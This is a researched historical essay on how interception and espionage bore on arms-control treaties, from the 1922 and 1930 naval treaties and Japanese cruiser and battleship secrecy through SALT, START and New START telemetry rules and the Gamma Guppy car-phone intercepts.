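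British officials told Stimson about the Japanese navy's opposition but not how they had learned of it, so he was acting on intercepted telegrams without knowing it. The British and American governments told their ambassadors in Tokyo to press Shidehara for a settlement. The intercepts gave them only a short lead, because Japanese naval officers began a press campaign against the compromise four days after GC&CS detected their opposition.

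The pressure on Tokyo mostly caused irritation. Reijiro Wakatsuki, who led the Japanese civilians in London, reported that it seemed like coercion and had hardened the naval delegates' resistance. MacDonald apologised to him, perhaps after reading that report. Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi accepted the compromise on 1 April as the basis for a treaty, and the delegates signed on 22 April.

### What the decrypts changed

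Ferris concludes in his commentary in Webster that the decrypts affected how Britain carried out its policy but not the policy itself. MacDonald had already decided to put American goodwill and disarmament ahead of British naval strength. The decrypts helped Craigie find terms that the other two sides could accept. He might have found such terms without the decrypts, since delaying the three cruisers was a fairly obvious solution, but Ferris thinks it would have been much harder. After 13 March the decrypts influenced the timing and form of British pressure on Tokyo, but Shidehara would have acted as he did anyway.

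This assessment relies on a good deal of inference. The Foreign Office destroyed its officials' comments on the decrypts, apparently by burning them. Historians have the decrypts, but they must work out who read them and what the readers thought from a few diaries and scattered references.

Interception probably helped Japan in one respect. The Japanese civilians had told the British openly that their admirals were resisting a deal. The British might have dismissed this as a tactic, since negotiators often plead trouble at home to get better terms. From the telegrams they learned that the split was real, and Ferris argues that this made Britain more willing to compromise. Under a promise not to intercept, Britain would have lacked this evidence that the Japanese were being honest. But reading telegrams was no substitute for inspecting ships, and the British still did not know that Japan's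 heavy cruisers already weighed more than it had declared.

Stimson's restraint seems to have done the United States little harm at London. Yardley later warned that closing his office had damaged American diplomacy there, but Ferris finds no reason to believe the Bureau could have helped. It could not have tapped the cables between London and Tokyo. The British would have detected any success, because they were reading the codes in which its reports would have reached Stimson. Reading British cables to Washington would have gained Stimson little, because the British told him in person everything in those cables.

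The friendship between Britain and the United States explains much of this. Both wanted a treaty and limits on Japan, so what Britain gained from its decrypts usually helped the United States too. Ferris adds that a negotiator in Stimson's position might have suffered heavily against a hostile power with the same advantage. The treaty is therefore weak evidence that one side can safely give up interception while a rival continues.

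At some point MacDonald told the Americans that Britain was reading their messages. In Webster's account, which relies on earlier work by Ferris, MacDonald wanted better relations with Washington and so warned a member of the US delegation not to report anything important in State Department codes. In a later monograph, Ferris places the warning after the conference, perhaps in 1933, and identifies its recipient as William Bullitt, an American diplomat. According to Bullitt, MacDonald told him that the British immediately decoded every message to or from the US embassy in London and had it on the responsible minister's desk the next morning.

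If the later date is right, Stimson's delegation got no such warning during the negotiations. By the next London naval conference, in 1936, the Americans took British codebreaking far more seriously. They responded to the news by guarding their messages better, but MacDonald's candour did not lead to any agreement to stop the codebreaking.

### Yardley's book in Japan

The Japanese public did not learn about the London decrypts at the time, but in June 1931 Yardley's *The American Black Chamber* disclosed how his office had read Japan's instructions during the Washington conference. The Saturday Evening Post's *Edward Snowden's Forgotten Predecessor* reports that the book sold 17,000 copies in the United States and almost twice as many in Japan. The Osaka Mainichi newspaper company published the Japanese translation, *ブラック・チェンバ* (1931), with a subtitle that means "How did America steal secret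 diplomatic telegrams?"

Two major newspapers serialised Yardley's book. Their headlines included "Betrayal of International Trust" and "Treachery at the Washington Conference," according to *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*. Critics blamed Shidehara, who had been ambassador in Washington in 1921, for failing to change the diplomatic code. By 1931 he was foreign minister and had helped get the London treaty through the cabinet. His opponents used the charge to attack the whole government.

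The Foreign Ministry also worried about its codes. In August 1931 its communications department asked to buy 138 copies of the book to warn embassies and legations that their systems were weak. The ministry soon began to replace its manual codes with a cipher machine. In October the US Navy reported that a "foreign power" had completely changed its naval communications, and that recovering the new systems would take the unit's entire staff at least two years.

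It is less clear how much of this the book caused. The usual account, which CIA's *Reader of Gentlemen's Mail* repeats in a review of a Yardley biography, is that outrage drove the Japanese to adopt more secure systems. But NSA's *Early Japanese Systems* describes a gradual and partial move to machines in the 1920s and 1930s as the equipment became more reliable. GC&CS had already encountered a Japanese cipher machine in the naval messages of early 1930, more than a year before the book appeared. Yardley probably hastened the change, at least in the Foreign Ministry, but his effect on the navy's codes is more doubtful.

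Japan may also have known about the codebreaking before the book came out. According to a 1967 memorandum prepared for the deputy director of central intelligence and cited by Smithsonian magazine, Yardley sold the secret to the Japanese embassy in June 1930 for $7,000. *The Impact of Herbert O. Yardley* (Nedved, 2023) finds no solid evidence that Yardley willingly gave Japan intelligence, and the sale remains disputed. If it did happen, the Foreign Ministry waited a year to warn its embassies, which would suggest that it reacted more to public embarrassment than to the loss of secrecy.

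The United States lost access to some Japanese messages only temporarily. The US Army began work on Red, an early Japanese diplomatic cipher machine, in 1936 and solved it fairly quickly. Frank Rowlett, one of the Army's leading codebreakers, thought Yardley's disclosures helped the United States more than they hurt it. Nedved credits the disclosures with pushing the country towards better cipher machines of its own.

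The political damage in Japan may have lasted longer. Ferris argues that news of the Washington decrypts, together with reports of Anglo-American pressure during the London conference, discredited both naval treaties and the Japanese liberals who had made them. He believes this helped lead Japan towards the Pacific War.

The newspaper attacks and the charges against Shidehara are well documented, but how much they affected Japan's later course is a matter of judgement. The London treaty already had powerful enemies in Japan in 1930, a year before Yardley's book appeared. The Navy General Staff, which directed operations, opposed it outright and accused the government of infringing its right of command. Ferris himself, in his commentary in Webster, treats the exposure of the codebreaking as only part of the reason for the backlash.

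The book probably did most harm by giving these opponents a better argument. Japan might well have accepted 60 per cent in 1921 even if nobody had read its telegrams. But after 1931 its navalists could tell the public that the Americans had won the ratio by cheating, and Shidehara could not prove them wrong.

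## Japanese warships in the 1930s and what intercepted messages revealed

The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited the size of warships, but neither gave any country the right to inspect another's. In the 1930s US Navy codebreakers read much of the Japanese navy's radio traffic and searched it for facts about the ships. In 1936 they corrected an old mistake about the speed of one battleship, but they learned almost nothing about the much larger battleships Japan built next.

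### Checking without inspectors

Under the treaties, each government told the others when it laid down and completed a ship, and gave the ship's main dimensions and "standard" displacement. Standard displacement was the weight of the ship when ready for sea, with its crew, ammunition and stores but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. The treaties limited new battleships to 35,000 tons by this measure and cruisers to 10,000.

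Governments compared these declarations with what they could find out themselves. *Realistic Caution and Ambivalent Optimism*, a study of US intelligence on Japan between the wars, identifies the two main sources as signals intelligence and attachés, the army and navy officers posted to embassies. Pyke (2016), in *Blinded by the Rising Sun?*, describes how American naval attachés followed Japanese shipbuilding through published budgets, parliamentary debates and visits to naval yards. The budgets were almost always truthful until the building programmes of the late 1930s.

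The yard visits were often informative at first. In 1923 an officer at Sasebo, a yard that specialised in destroyers and other light ships, told the American attaché that Japanese cruisers and destroyers carried at least one spare torpedo for each tube. The officer was so forthcoming that the attaché suspected a trick. In 1930 the attaché asked a worker about the propellers of a new destroyer, and the officer in charge volunteered a measurement, which the attaché confirmed by eye.

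But Japan allowed the visits as a courtesy and could stop them. After February 1931 the Americans did not inspect Sasebo again for about five years. The attaché complained that the 1936 visit had produced "no information of any value", and in 1937 the yard refused to show him its dry docks or the slipways where it built ships.

Even in an open yard, a visitor could not tell whether a ship met its weight limit. He could count the guns and estimate the length, but could not see the hull under water or know how much fuel was on board. In 1929 the attaché got close enough to the heavy cruiser Haguro to correct errors in American drawings of its class. Those cruisers were at least 1,000 tons over the treaty limit, yet the US Navy's Second World War handbook still underestimated the displacement, speed or both of every class of Japanese heavy cruiser.

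### A cruiser heavier than its declared weight

The cruiser Mogami shows how far a declaration could be from the truth. By the early 1930s Japan had used up its treaty allowance of heavy cruisers and could add only light ones, with guns no larger than 6.1 inches. It announced four light cruisers of 8,500 tons each. The Naval General Staff secretly demanded a design whose guns the navy could quickly replace with 8-inch ones if Japan left the treaties. The designers' plans were already 1,000 tons over the announced figure.

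Pyke gives Mogami's displacement on completion as 11,169 tons and concludes that the ship broke the treaty limits. That figure is 2,669 tons above the declared 8,500, but it is the "normal" displacement, which includes some fuel, so the excess was smaller by the treaty's own measure. The declared figure was still false, because the ship displaced more than 8,500 tons even as designed.

Foreign navies knew that Mogami had a problem but misunderstood it. During its sea trials in 1935, welds failed, fuel tanks ruptured and the hull bent so badly that two gun turrets could not turn properly. The story became public, and American observers concluded that Japan had built a barely seaworthy light cruiser. The Japanese navy then rebuilt the class, bringing the ships to almost 13,000 tons, and later gave them the 8-inch guns.

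In April 1940 the American attaché correctly reported the new guns and explained that the designers had planned for them from the start. The Bureau of Ordnance, the US Navy's weapons office, dismissed his report because it thought the ships could not carry the weight. A year later William Puleston, a former head of US naval intelligence, still described the ships in a book as 8,500-ton vessels with 6-inch guns. The Americans worked out the ships' true size only after photographing the burning wreck of one of Mogami's sister ships at the Battle of Midway in 1942.

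The US Navy also believed false reports of Japanese cruisers of about 17,000 tons with 11-inch guns. No such ships existed, but several supposedly reliable sources described them, and an informant at the Yokosuka dockyard provided the basis for a sketch of one. According to Pyke, the United States ordered six large cruisers to counter them, and Japan responded by ordering six of its own, which it never began building. Inspections might have prevented both orders by letting Japan prove that the original cruisers did not exist.

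### The Nagato message

The US Navy's codebreaking unit survived the closure of the Cipher Bureau and continued after Congress passed the Communications Act of 1934. According to Parker's (1994) history of the unit, *Pearl Harbor Revisited*, the act made communications intelligence illegal.

Safford, who became head of the unit in 1936, considered one message from that year the most important result of solving the Japanese navy's 1930 code. It reported that the battleship Nagato had exceeded 26 knots in trials after a long rebuilding. The US Navy had believed that Nagato and its sister ship Mutsu could make only about 23.5. Safford recalled "consternation in the highest echelons of the Navy Department", because the new American battleships, still at the blueprint stage, were designed to make only 24. He wrote that the navy therefore raised the speed of the first two, North Carolina and Washington,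 to 27 knots, and that of later ships to 28.

Safford wrote this account after he retired. According to the reviewer's note at the front, it is not an official Navy history and makes no claim to be complete or accurate. Later histories give it little independent support, because Pyke cites Safford for the change in speed and Parker tells the story in very similar terms.

The design history of North Carolina and Washington contradicts the claim that an intercepted message raised their required speed from 24 knots to 27. The first three studies for these ships, from mid-1935, all called for at least 30 knots. Designers also drew up 23-knot versions that September, but the General Board, a group of senior officers who advised on ship design, chose faster ships. The plan that became the North Carolina class dates from 20 August 1936 and already specified 27 knots. Parker dates the news about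 Japanese battleship speeds to late 1936. If that is right, the message came too late to have raised the requirement.

The navy had other reasons to want speed. Many officers favoured fast battleships that could escort aircraft carriers and counter Japan's older but faster Kongō-class ships. The General Board preferred a design of about 30 knots, but the acting secretary of the navy chose the 27-knot plan because it carried more guns.

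Safford's story fits the next class, the South Dakotas, much better. Their early requirements allowed a top speed as low as 22.5 or 23 knots. After the codebreakers reported on Nagato, the designers looked for ways to fit more powerful machinery into a short hull and reach about 26 knots. The finished ships were designed for 27.5 knots, though some commanders wanted at least 27 anyway so that the new ships could keep up with the North Carolinas. The message probably helped make some American battleships faster, but Safford seems to have also credited it with an earlier decision.

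The reported speed is also puzzling. Nagato reached 26.7 knots when it was new, in 1920, but only 25 in trials after the rebuilding, which had made it much heavier. The message may have contained an older figure, the translator may have made a mistake, or Safford may have misremembered. The Americans had underestimated the ship's speed for some sixteen years, and their corrected figure seems to have been about a knot too high. They also missed a more important increase in the speed of the Kongō class, which rebuilding raised to 30 knots. Safford put it at 26 when he compared those ships with Nagato, and as late as 1940 the American attaché thought only that one of them might exceed 27.

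A faster Nagato broke no treaty, because the treaties limited tonnage and guns but not speed. Hall (1982) argues in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* that the system's breakdown exposed the weakness of limits that were neither geographically nor technically comprehensive. Japan had also announced in 1934 that it would leave the treaties, and its obligations expired at the end of 1936, perhaps only weeks after the Americans read the message.

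The rebuilding may have broken a different rule, the 1922 treaty's limit of 3,000 tons on what a government could add to an existing battleship to protect it against aircraft and submarines. By 1944 Nagato's standard displacement was about 6,300 tons greater than when it was new, and most of the increase probably came from the rebuilding. Safford does not mention anything in the message about weight. *Nagato Class* (1942), a recognition sheet from the Division of Naval Intelligence, gives the ship a speed of 26 knots but still lists a standard displacement of 32,720 tons, close to its weight before the rebuilding. The codebreakers had uncovered a military secret, but not the increase in weight that might have proved a violation.

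### The Yamato class

Japan began planning the Yamato class in the autumn of 1935 and approved the final design in July 1936, while the treaties still bound it. Yamato, the first ship, did not breach the treaties because Japan began building it in 1937, after they had ceased to apply. At 64,000 tons, with nine 18.1-inch guns, it far exceeded their limits.

Japan still tried hard to hide the ships. The navy concealed part of their cost in its budget behind fictitious destroyers, and gave the guns an official name that implied a calibre of 15.9 inches. It built Yamato at Kure, where it put up fences and covered the harbour-side windows of passing trains. It built the second ship, Musashi, at Nagasaki, where it hung large curtains around the yard and put up a warehouse to block the view from the American consulate.

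Safford writes that codebreaking never revealed the tonnage, speed or main-gun calibre of these ships, because the Japanese "never sent this information by radio." His unit could know only that the figures were not in the messages it had intercepted and translated. It had too few translators to read everything, and took until 1937 to finish its report on Japanese manoeuvres held in 1933. But his explanation is plausible, given how carefully Japan guarded the ships in other ways. The Americans could infer from the Nagato message that the new battleships would make at least 26 knots, close to the actual 27, but they had no similar clue to the size of the guns.

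American estimates therefore depended on attachés, rumours and guesswork, as figures collected by Pyke show.

| Date | Who made the estimate | Displacement | Main guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1938 | Foreign naval attachés in Tokyo, as summarised by the American attaché | Considerably more than 35,000 tons | 16-inch |
| October 1939 | American naval attaché | 40,000 to 43,000 tons | Twelve 16-inch |
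| December 1944 | US Office of Naval Intelligence | 45,000 tons | Nine 16-inch |
| Actual ship | | 64,000 tons | Nine 18.1-inch |

In January 1939 a British assistant attaché at Nagasaki estimated from welders' lights, visible through the screens, that the hull was more than 720 feet long. It was 839 feet long. Direct questions produced even less. A Japanese navy spokesman once denied that Japan was building any ships "of 40,000 or 45,000 tons", which was literally true, and an admiral present could not hide a smile. American intelligence officers in the Pacific eventually did better than the office in Washington. According to an account quoted by NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, they had a good idea of the ships' size by early 1944, and a talkative prisoner confirmed it that September.

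Japan's secrecy weakened the limits that still applied to other countries. The United States, Britain and France had signed a new treaty in 1936 without Japan, and it let them raise their limits if a country outside the treaty built larger ships. When Japan would not say what it was building, they raised the maximum size of a battleship from 35,000 to 45,000 tons.

Interception worked much better on the Japanese fleet at sea, where ships had to use radio. According to Safford, it provided advance information on all the important naval moves in the invasion of China. The codebreakers could learn a good deal even from messages they could not read. In 1933, according to Parker, they worked out Japanese ship movements and war plans entirely from the pattern of radio traffic.

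Japan's shipyards and navy ministry were in the same country, so they could send plans by courier or use landlines, which American listening stations in Guam and the Philippines could not reach. Japan also had the most reason to keep its greatest secrets off the radio. Interception finds only what the target sends over a channel the interceptor can reach, so the lack of messages about an enormous battleship was poor evidence that Japan was not building one. If the United States had promised in the 1930s not to read Japan's messages, it would have lost the Nagato report and much of its knowledge of the fleet's movements, but it would still have known about as much about the size of Japan's new ships.

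## US–Soviet missile treaties and the protected right to watch

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against missiles, and an Interim Agreement that limited launchers for long-range missiles. Together they are known as SALT I, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. Like the naval treaties between the wars, neither agreement provided for inspectors. Each side would use its own satellites, radars and listening stations to check the other's compliance, and each promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring. Later treaties added rules about the signals from missile tests, but probably none of these treaties protected listening to people.

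### From espionage to verification

In 1960 the Soviet Union regarded spying from the air and from space as illegal. It shot down an American U-2 spy plane that May, and in October a Soviet writer argued that existing law did not permit satellite espionage. *Breakout*, a top-secret study that Harris drafted at the Rand Corporation in 1976, describes how Soviet officials distinguished observation, which they might tolerate, from espionage, which they would not. Khrushchev reportedly accepted in 1963 that satellites could carry out disarmament inspections. But Harris warned that the Soviet Union had never given up its legal case against spying from space, and could revive it whenever it wanted an excuse to disable an American satellite.

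American officials had come to trust their satellite photographs. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* draws on declassified files from the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which ran the satellites. By 1968 intelligence analysts were confident enough to state without qualification that the Soviet Union had started no new intercontinental missile complexes in the past year, because they reasoned that the Corona satellites would have photographed any. NRO officers were more cautious and complained of the "patent optimism" in other agencies' studies of verification.

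The talks also increased the demand for intelligence. In 1969 the Nixon administration cancelled a new photographic satellite, Hexagon, to save money. It reversed the decision partly because the CIA pointed out that the American proposals for SALT assumed Hexagon would be available.

Satellite capabilities influenced what the two sides agreed to limit. Missile silos and large radars are hard to hide from a camera, so the 1972 agreements limited launchers and defensive sites. A ban on testing missiles with several warheads was much harder to define, because these missiles release several objects in space. American photographic satellites did too, since they sent their film home in capsules, of which Hexagon carried four. The NRO tried to find wording that would ban the missile tests without affecting the satellites and reported that it could not. Harris thought negotiators were often tempted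 to choose limits they could verify over limits that mattered more.

### What Article XII required

The first paragraph of Article XII of the ABM Treaty provides that each side will use the "national technical means of verification at its disposal", in line with generally recognised principles of international law, to check that the other is complying. The second bars each side from interfering with the other's means when they operate in this way. The third bars deliberate concealment measures that impede this checking, but does not require changes to current construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul practices. The Interim Agreement, reprinted in Aerospace Corporation (2021), contains the same three paragraphs. A proposed US–China agreement on AI training borrows much of the wording.

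When the State Department (1972) submitted the agreements to President Nixon, it gave disabling a satellite that was checking the treaty as an example of interference. Covering a new missile site to hide it from satellite cameras would be deliberate concealment, but a shipyard that had always built submarines under a roof could continue to do so. Either government could take a complaint to a new joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, which met in private.

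In the abstract of their chapter on space weapons, Garwin and Sagdeev, an American and a Soviet physicist, credit the treaty with setting the precedent of openly accepting national technical means. That acceptance covered only the checking of "the provisions of this Treaty". A satellite that counted silos might also find targets for a nuclear attack or follow a war in the Middle East, and Harris concluded that the Soviet Union had virtually no legal duty not to interfere with it while it did so. But it is hard to blind a camera for one purpose without blinding it for another, so in practice the article probably protected more watching than it strictly covered.

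### Why nobody defined the term

Neither agreement defines "national technical means". The phrase was a euphemism for intelligence satellites and other collection systems, which neither government discussed in public. The NRO was determined to avoid officially stating that the United States operated such satellites. President Carter made the first public acknowledgement in 1978.

In May 1969 Thomas Paine, the head of NASA, proposed an open alternative, a separate satellite system that would be used only to verify agreements and whose existence both sides could admit. The secret satellites could then have stayed secret even if one of them detected a violation, because the United States could have based its public challenge on the open system. The government did not adopt the proposal, and the vague phrase let it use the secret satellites without describing them.

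A definition would also have forced the two sides to settle which kinds of spying were lawful. The American delegation planned to state for the record that neither side would have to change its current operating practices, and the Soviet delegation agreed to stay silent. In February 1972 the Soviet negotiators decided instead that they would answer any such statement by saying Article XII was adequate by itself.

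The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted an agreed statement that current practices were legal, while the State Department and the CIA wanted no formal statement. One NRO officer speculated that without a statement, the Soviet Union might some day challenge the satellites or American listening stations in other countries. In the end, the State Department used nearly the same words in its letter to Nixon, as its own explanation of the article. Each government could therefore sign the treaty while keeping its own view of what the text permitted.

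### What telemetry reveals

Photographs of a missile show its length and diameter but reveal little about the weight it can carry. American analysts estimated that from telemetry, the data a missile transmits by radio during a test flight, which includes readings of acceleration, fuel flow and engine pressure. Any antenna within range can pick up the signal. The United States listened from ground stations around the Soviet border, from ships and aircraft, and, starting in 1970, with a satellite called Rhyolite.

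An important figure was throw-weight, the combined weight of a missile's warheads, the mechanism that releases them and any devices for getting past defences. Analysts could estimate it from Newton's second law, which makes an object's mass equal to the force on it divided by its acceleration. Suppose that fuel flow implies a thrust of 100,000 newtons just before the last main engine shuts down, and that the missile's accelerometer reads 25 metres per second squared. The remaining mass is

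100,000 ÷ 25 = 4,000 kilograms

If the empty final stage weighs about 1,000 kilograms, the throw-weight is about 3,000 kilograms. These numbers are invented, and real analysts had to combine many uncertain readings, but they could not do the calculation without knowing the acceleration.

SALT II, which Carter and Brezhnev signed in June 1979, set several limits that depended on such estimates. It capped the throw-weight of some missiles and let each side test only one new type of light land-based missile. A change of more than 5 per cent in an existing missile's throw-weight could make it a new type. The treaty also counted the manoeuvres a missile made to aim and release warheads, even if it released nothing. Encryption could hide all of this. Radar would still show the missile's path, but the readings from inside it would be useless without the key.

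Article XV of SALT II repeats the three paragraphs of 1972. An attached understanding, in the text published by the Federation of American Scientists, allowed each side to transmit telemetry from its tests however it liked, including in encrypted form. But neither side could deliberately deny the other telemetric information "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance". A government could therefore encrypt readings about a warhead's accuracy, which the treaty did not limit, but not readings the other side needed to calculate throw-weight.

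This rule was difficult to enforce because the side conducting the test decided what to encrypt. When the United States complained, Soviet officials asked which readings it was missing. American officials did not want to answer in detail, because a full answer would have revealed what they could intercept and how they used it.

Encryption was one of several ways to keep the data from a listener. *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass*, a press report from the time of the Senate's debate on SALT II, describes what American officials called a "tape bucket". After each stage of the flight, the missile ejected a capsule of recorded data, which came down by parachute. In the report, one official said the Soviet Union had worked on the system ever since it discovered how much the Americans depended on intercepted telemetry. A tester could also transmit no data. General Lew Allen of the NRO warned in 1972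 that the Soviet Union might disguise a missile defence as an air-defence weapon and test it without telemetry. The United States could hardly object, because air-defence tests often had none.

### From the compliance dispute to an exchange of tapes

The Senate never approved SALT II, but both governments said they would observe its limits. In January 1984 President Reagan reported to Congress that Soviet encryption violated the telemetry rule. The two governments also disagreed about the SS-25 missile, which the Soviet Union described as a modernised version of an old one and the United States considered a forbidden second new type. Whether it counted as a new type depended partly on its throw-weight, which encryption made harder to establish. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Reagan cited both the SS-25 and the encryption when he abandoned the agreement in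 1986.

The Soviet Union also faced accusations of direct interference. The Heritage Foundation's *Violating SALT* (1984) reported that the Soviets were jamming American satellites that monitored missile tests. Heritage was campaigning against what it saw as Soviet cheating and relied on newspaper reports and unnamed officials, so this charge is much weaker than the one about encryption, which any listening station could observe.

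The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in 1991, made it unnecessary to decide whether a particular measurement was needed for verification. Article X required each side to take measurements during every flight test of a long-range missile and to broadcast all of them. With limited exceptions, it banned encryption, jamming, narrow radio beams and ejected capsules. The testing side also had to hand over recordings afterwards and the information needed to interpret them. The United States, which had previously intercepted Soviet telemetry without permission, now received it by agreement. Its listening stations remained useful for checking the recordings.

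Its successor, New START, took effect in 2011 and required much less. It did not limit throw-weight, and inspectors could check the number of warheads on a missile directly, so there was less need for the data. A full exchange would also have favoured the Americans, because Russia was testing new missiles while the United States mostly tested old ones.

| Agreement | Encryption of test data | Exchange of recordings |
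|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Not mentioned; a general ban on deliberate concealment | None |
| SALT II, 1979, never in force | Allowed unless it impeded verification | None |
| START I, in force 1994 to 2009 | Banned, with limited exceptions | After flight tests, with data for interpreting them |
| New START, in force 2011 to 2026 | No general ban | An equal number each, for at most five launches a year |

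In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START. *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now* (Drozdenko, 2026) describes the suspension as an attempt to gain leverage over American aid policy during the war in Ukraine. Russia stopped exchanging data and refused inspections, and the United States stopped providing telemetry that June. Russia said it would still respect the numerical limits. Satellites can count silos and submarines but not the warheads under a missile's nose cone, so without inspections the United States could not be sure that Russia was complying. An American assessment quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* found that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024.

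New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep to the treaty's central limits for another year without verification, but Trump declined (Arms Control Association, *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*, 2026). Six days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister said that Moscow would observe the limits as long as it saw Washington doing the same (Isachenkov, *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*, 2026). This policy depends on each side being able to monitor the other's missiles, but the duty not to interfere with this monitoring ended with the treaty. Similar clauses in two 1970s treaties cover only the monitoring of underground nuclear explosions.

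Nothing has replaced New START. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks on a successor should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). Trump, Putin and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*). But China, whose arsenal is smaller, was still resisting a three-way treaty (Outlook India, 2026, *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together*).

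### The Soviet leaders' car telephones

While negotiators were preparing SALT I, Americans at the Moscow embassy were intercepting calls from the radio telephones in Soviet leaders' limousines, in an operation known as Gamma Guppy (often spelled "Gupy"). Burnham (1985), in the *New York Times*, dated the start of the eavesdropping to about 1960 and thought the equipment was probably no more than an antenna on the embassy roof. A caption in the National Security Archive's *CIA and Signals Intelligence* (2015) places the operation in the late 1960s and early 1970s.

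Some of what they heard was personal and had little to do with missile launchers. It included signs that some leaders were seriously ill and that others had drinking problems, which could be valuable to a government trying to predict who would be in power the next year.

The intelligence historian Jeffrey Richelson writes in *The U.S. Intelligence Community* that the Americans intercepted a telephone call between Brezhnev and his defence minister, Andrei Grechko, shortly before the signing of SALT I. Grechko assured Brezhnev that a large new missile, the SS-19, would fit into the launch tubes of the smaller SS-11 and so would be permitted. The Interim Agreement banned converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but the two sides had not agreed on how big a heavy missile was. If the story is right, the Americans learned from the call that the Soviets planned to use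 this gap, before there were any finished silos for a satellite to photograph.

The information seems to have made little difference to the agreement. The United States signed it anyway, adding only its own statement of what it would consider a heavy missile. The conversation did not reveal a violation either, since Grechko was describing something he thought the text allowed. Burnham's article does not mention the conversation or any other contribution to the talks.

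The columnist Jack Anderson disclosed the eavesdropping in September 1971. A senior American intelligence official told Burnham that the column led to "all radios going dead", and that when they came back on, the conversations were encrypted. Burnham found no firm evidence of when or how the Soviet Union learned of the eavesdropping, so it may have known earlier. If Richelson is right that the Americans had to decode the Grechko conversation, encryption did not end the collection completely. But the column had made the source much harder to use at the time when the negotiators might most have wanted it.

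Telemetry and conversation are different kinds of evidence. Telemetry describes a particular object that a treaty limits, and the engineers who designed the test need accurate readings. Two governments can list the readings they need and exchange recordings of them. Leaders talking in a car may move from a missile to a colleague's health to their lowest acceptable offer in the same minute, and they may be mistaken or lying. It is hard to imagine a clause that would give the other side only the part about compliance. Harris also worried that Soviet counterintelligence might be feeding false information into the CIA's interception inside the Soviet Union, because some of that interception depended on agents and on leads from defectors whose loyalty was uncertain.

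### Did the treaties protect this kind of listening?

Article XII does not clearly exclude an antenna on an embassy roof. Such an antenna was technical equipment belonging to a national government, and the parties had deliberately left "national technical means" undefined. A lawyer could argue that the article covered any signals equipment used to check the treaty.

The conditions in the article make this argument difficult. The collection had to serve verification, which conversations about drinking did not. It also had to be consistent with generally recognised principles of international law. Under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, diplomats may find out about conditions in the host country only by lawful means, and may not use the embassy in ways incompatible with its functions. Terry (2020) argues that peacetime espionage, traditional or electronic, is usually clearly unlawful.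 The more common view is that international law does not regulate spying as such, but even then, the absence of a rule against an antenna would not give a state the right to operate it without interference.

The two governments' behaviour suggests that neither thought the ban on deliberate concealment covered private conversations. SALT II restricted the encryption of telemetry but did not mention the encryption of speech. In early 1984, while Reagan was accusing the Soviet Union of illegally encrypting its missile data, the United States was fitting scramblers to the telephones in 86 of its officials' limousines. If scrambling these telephones had counted as deliberate concealment, the United States would have been breaking the rule it was trying to enforce.

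According to Michigan Law's summary of his view, Steven Ratner, a professor of international law, counts checking that states obey treaties among the types of spying that international law explicitly allows. This fairly describes the satellites and the telemetry stations, but it is too broad for the Gamma Guppy operation. The treaties did not forbid the United States to listen, or the Soviet Union to scramble its telephones, jam the antenna or complain to the ambassador.

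### Does tolerated spying make cooperation possible?

Christopher Baker's *Tolerance of International Espionage* (2003) argues that states tolerate being spied on because spying helps them cooperate. Baker starts from functionalism, the theory that states cooperate on practical matters because they cannot meet their people's needs alone. He argues that international law neither endorses nor prohibits espionage, so it remains available as a tool for making agreements work.

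He thinks espionage helps before an agreement by telling each side what the other really wants. A government that suspects a trap may refuse to negotiate until its spies reassure it. After the agreement is signed, espionage helps because ordinary verification has gaps. Inspectors often come on an agreed date, so the host can prepare. India once hid its preparations for a nuclear test by scheduling the work around the known orbits of satellites, and no satellite can see inside a closed building or detect what a minister is thinking. If a party's spies confirm what its partner has told it, it will trust that partner more next time.

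Baker adds that legislators may reject intrusive inspections as an affront to sovereignty, which leaves negotiators with a weak verification regime. Negotiators can accept this if they know that their spies will detect violations the regime misses. He concludes that states are unlikely to sign security agreements unless they can use every available means of checking compliance.

The history of SALT I supports part of this. The United States was confident in its secretly gathered satellite photographs before the negotiations began, and Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, said in 1972 that this confidence had allowed Nixon to enter the talks and sign the agreements. Without the satellites, the United States would have needed inspectors, whom the Soviet Union was not then willing to admit.

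But Baker defines espionage as deceitful collection by people whom the target has not authorised, which excludes the satellites and telemetry stations. He separates it from national technical means, which treaties recognise, and criticises another scholar for treating spying as just one more method of verification. The remaining evidence from SALT I is material like Gamma Guppy, which offers one reported conversation about a loophole that the United States accepted anyway. Agents and other secret sources may have contributed more, but the satellites get much more credit in the public record of the negotiations.

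The United States could rely on intercepting missile telemetry only while the Soviet Union broadcast it unencrypted, and the Soviets hid more of it as they learned how much the Americans depended on it. The two sides eventually solved the problem by agreeing to share the data. Secret collection had shown the Americans what to ask for and gave them a way to check what they received, but it could not have given them the same assurance by itself once encryption became routine.

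Baker suggests that better spying might have exposed North Korea's secret nuclear work years before 2002, while a peaceful settlement was still possible. This example of a failure is also awkward for his argument, because the crisis of October 2002 began when American officials confronted North Korea with intelligence about its uranium programme, and the 1994 agreement collapsed within months. Earlier evidence might have led to a better outcome, or only ended the agreement sooner.

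Baker says little about the harm that spying can do to the country being watched. Harris's draft describes satellites that could verify a treaty but also guide an attack on the other side's missiles. Coe and Vaynman's explanation of why arms control is rare centres on this danger. Baker also assumes that a government will use what it learns about its partner's needs to reach a deal that suits both, but in 1921 Hughes used Japan's instructions to its negotiators to hold out for the ratio he wanted.

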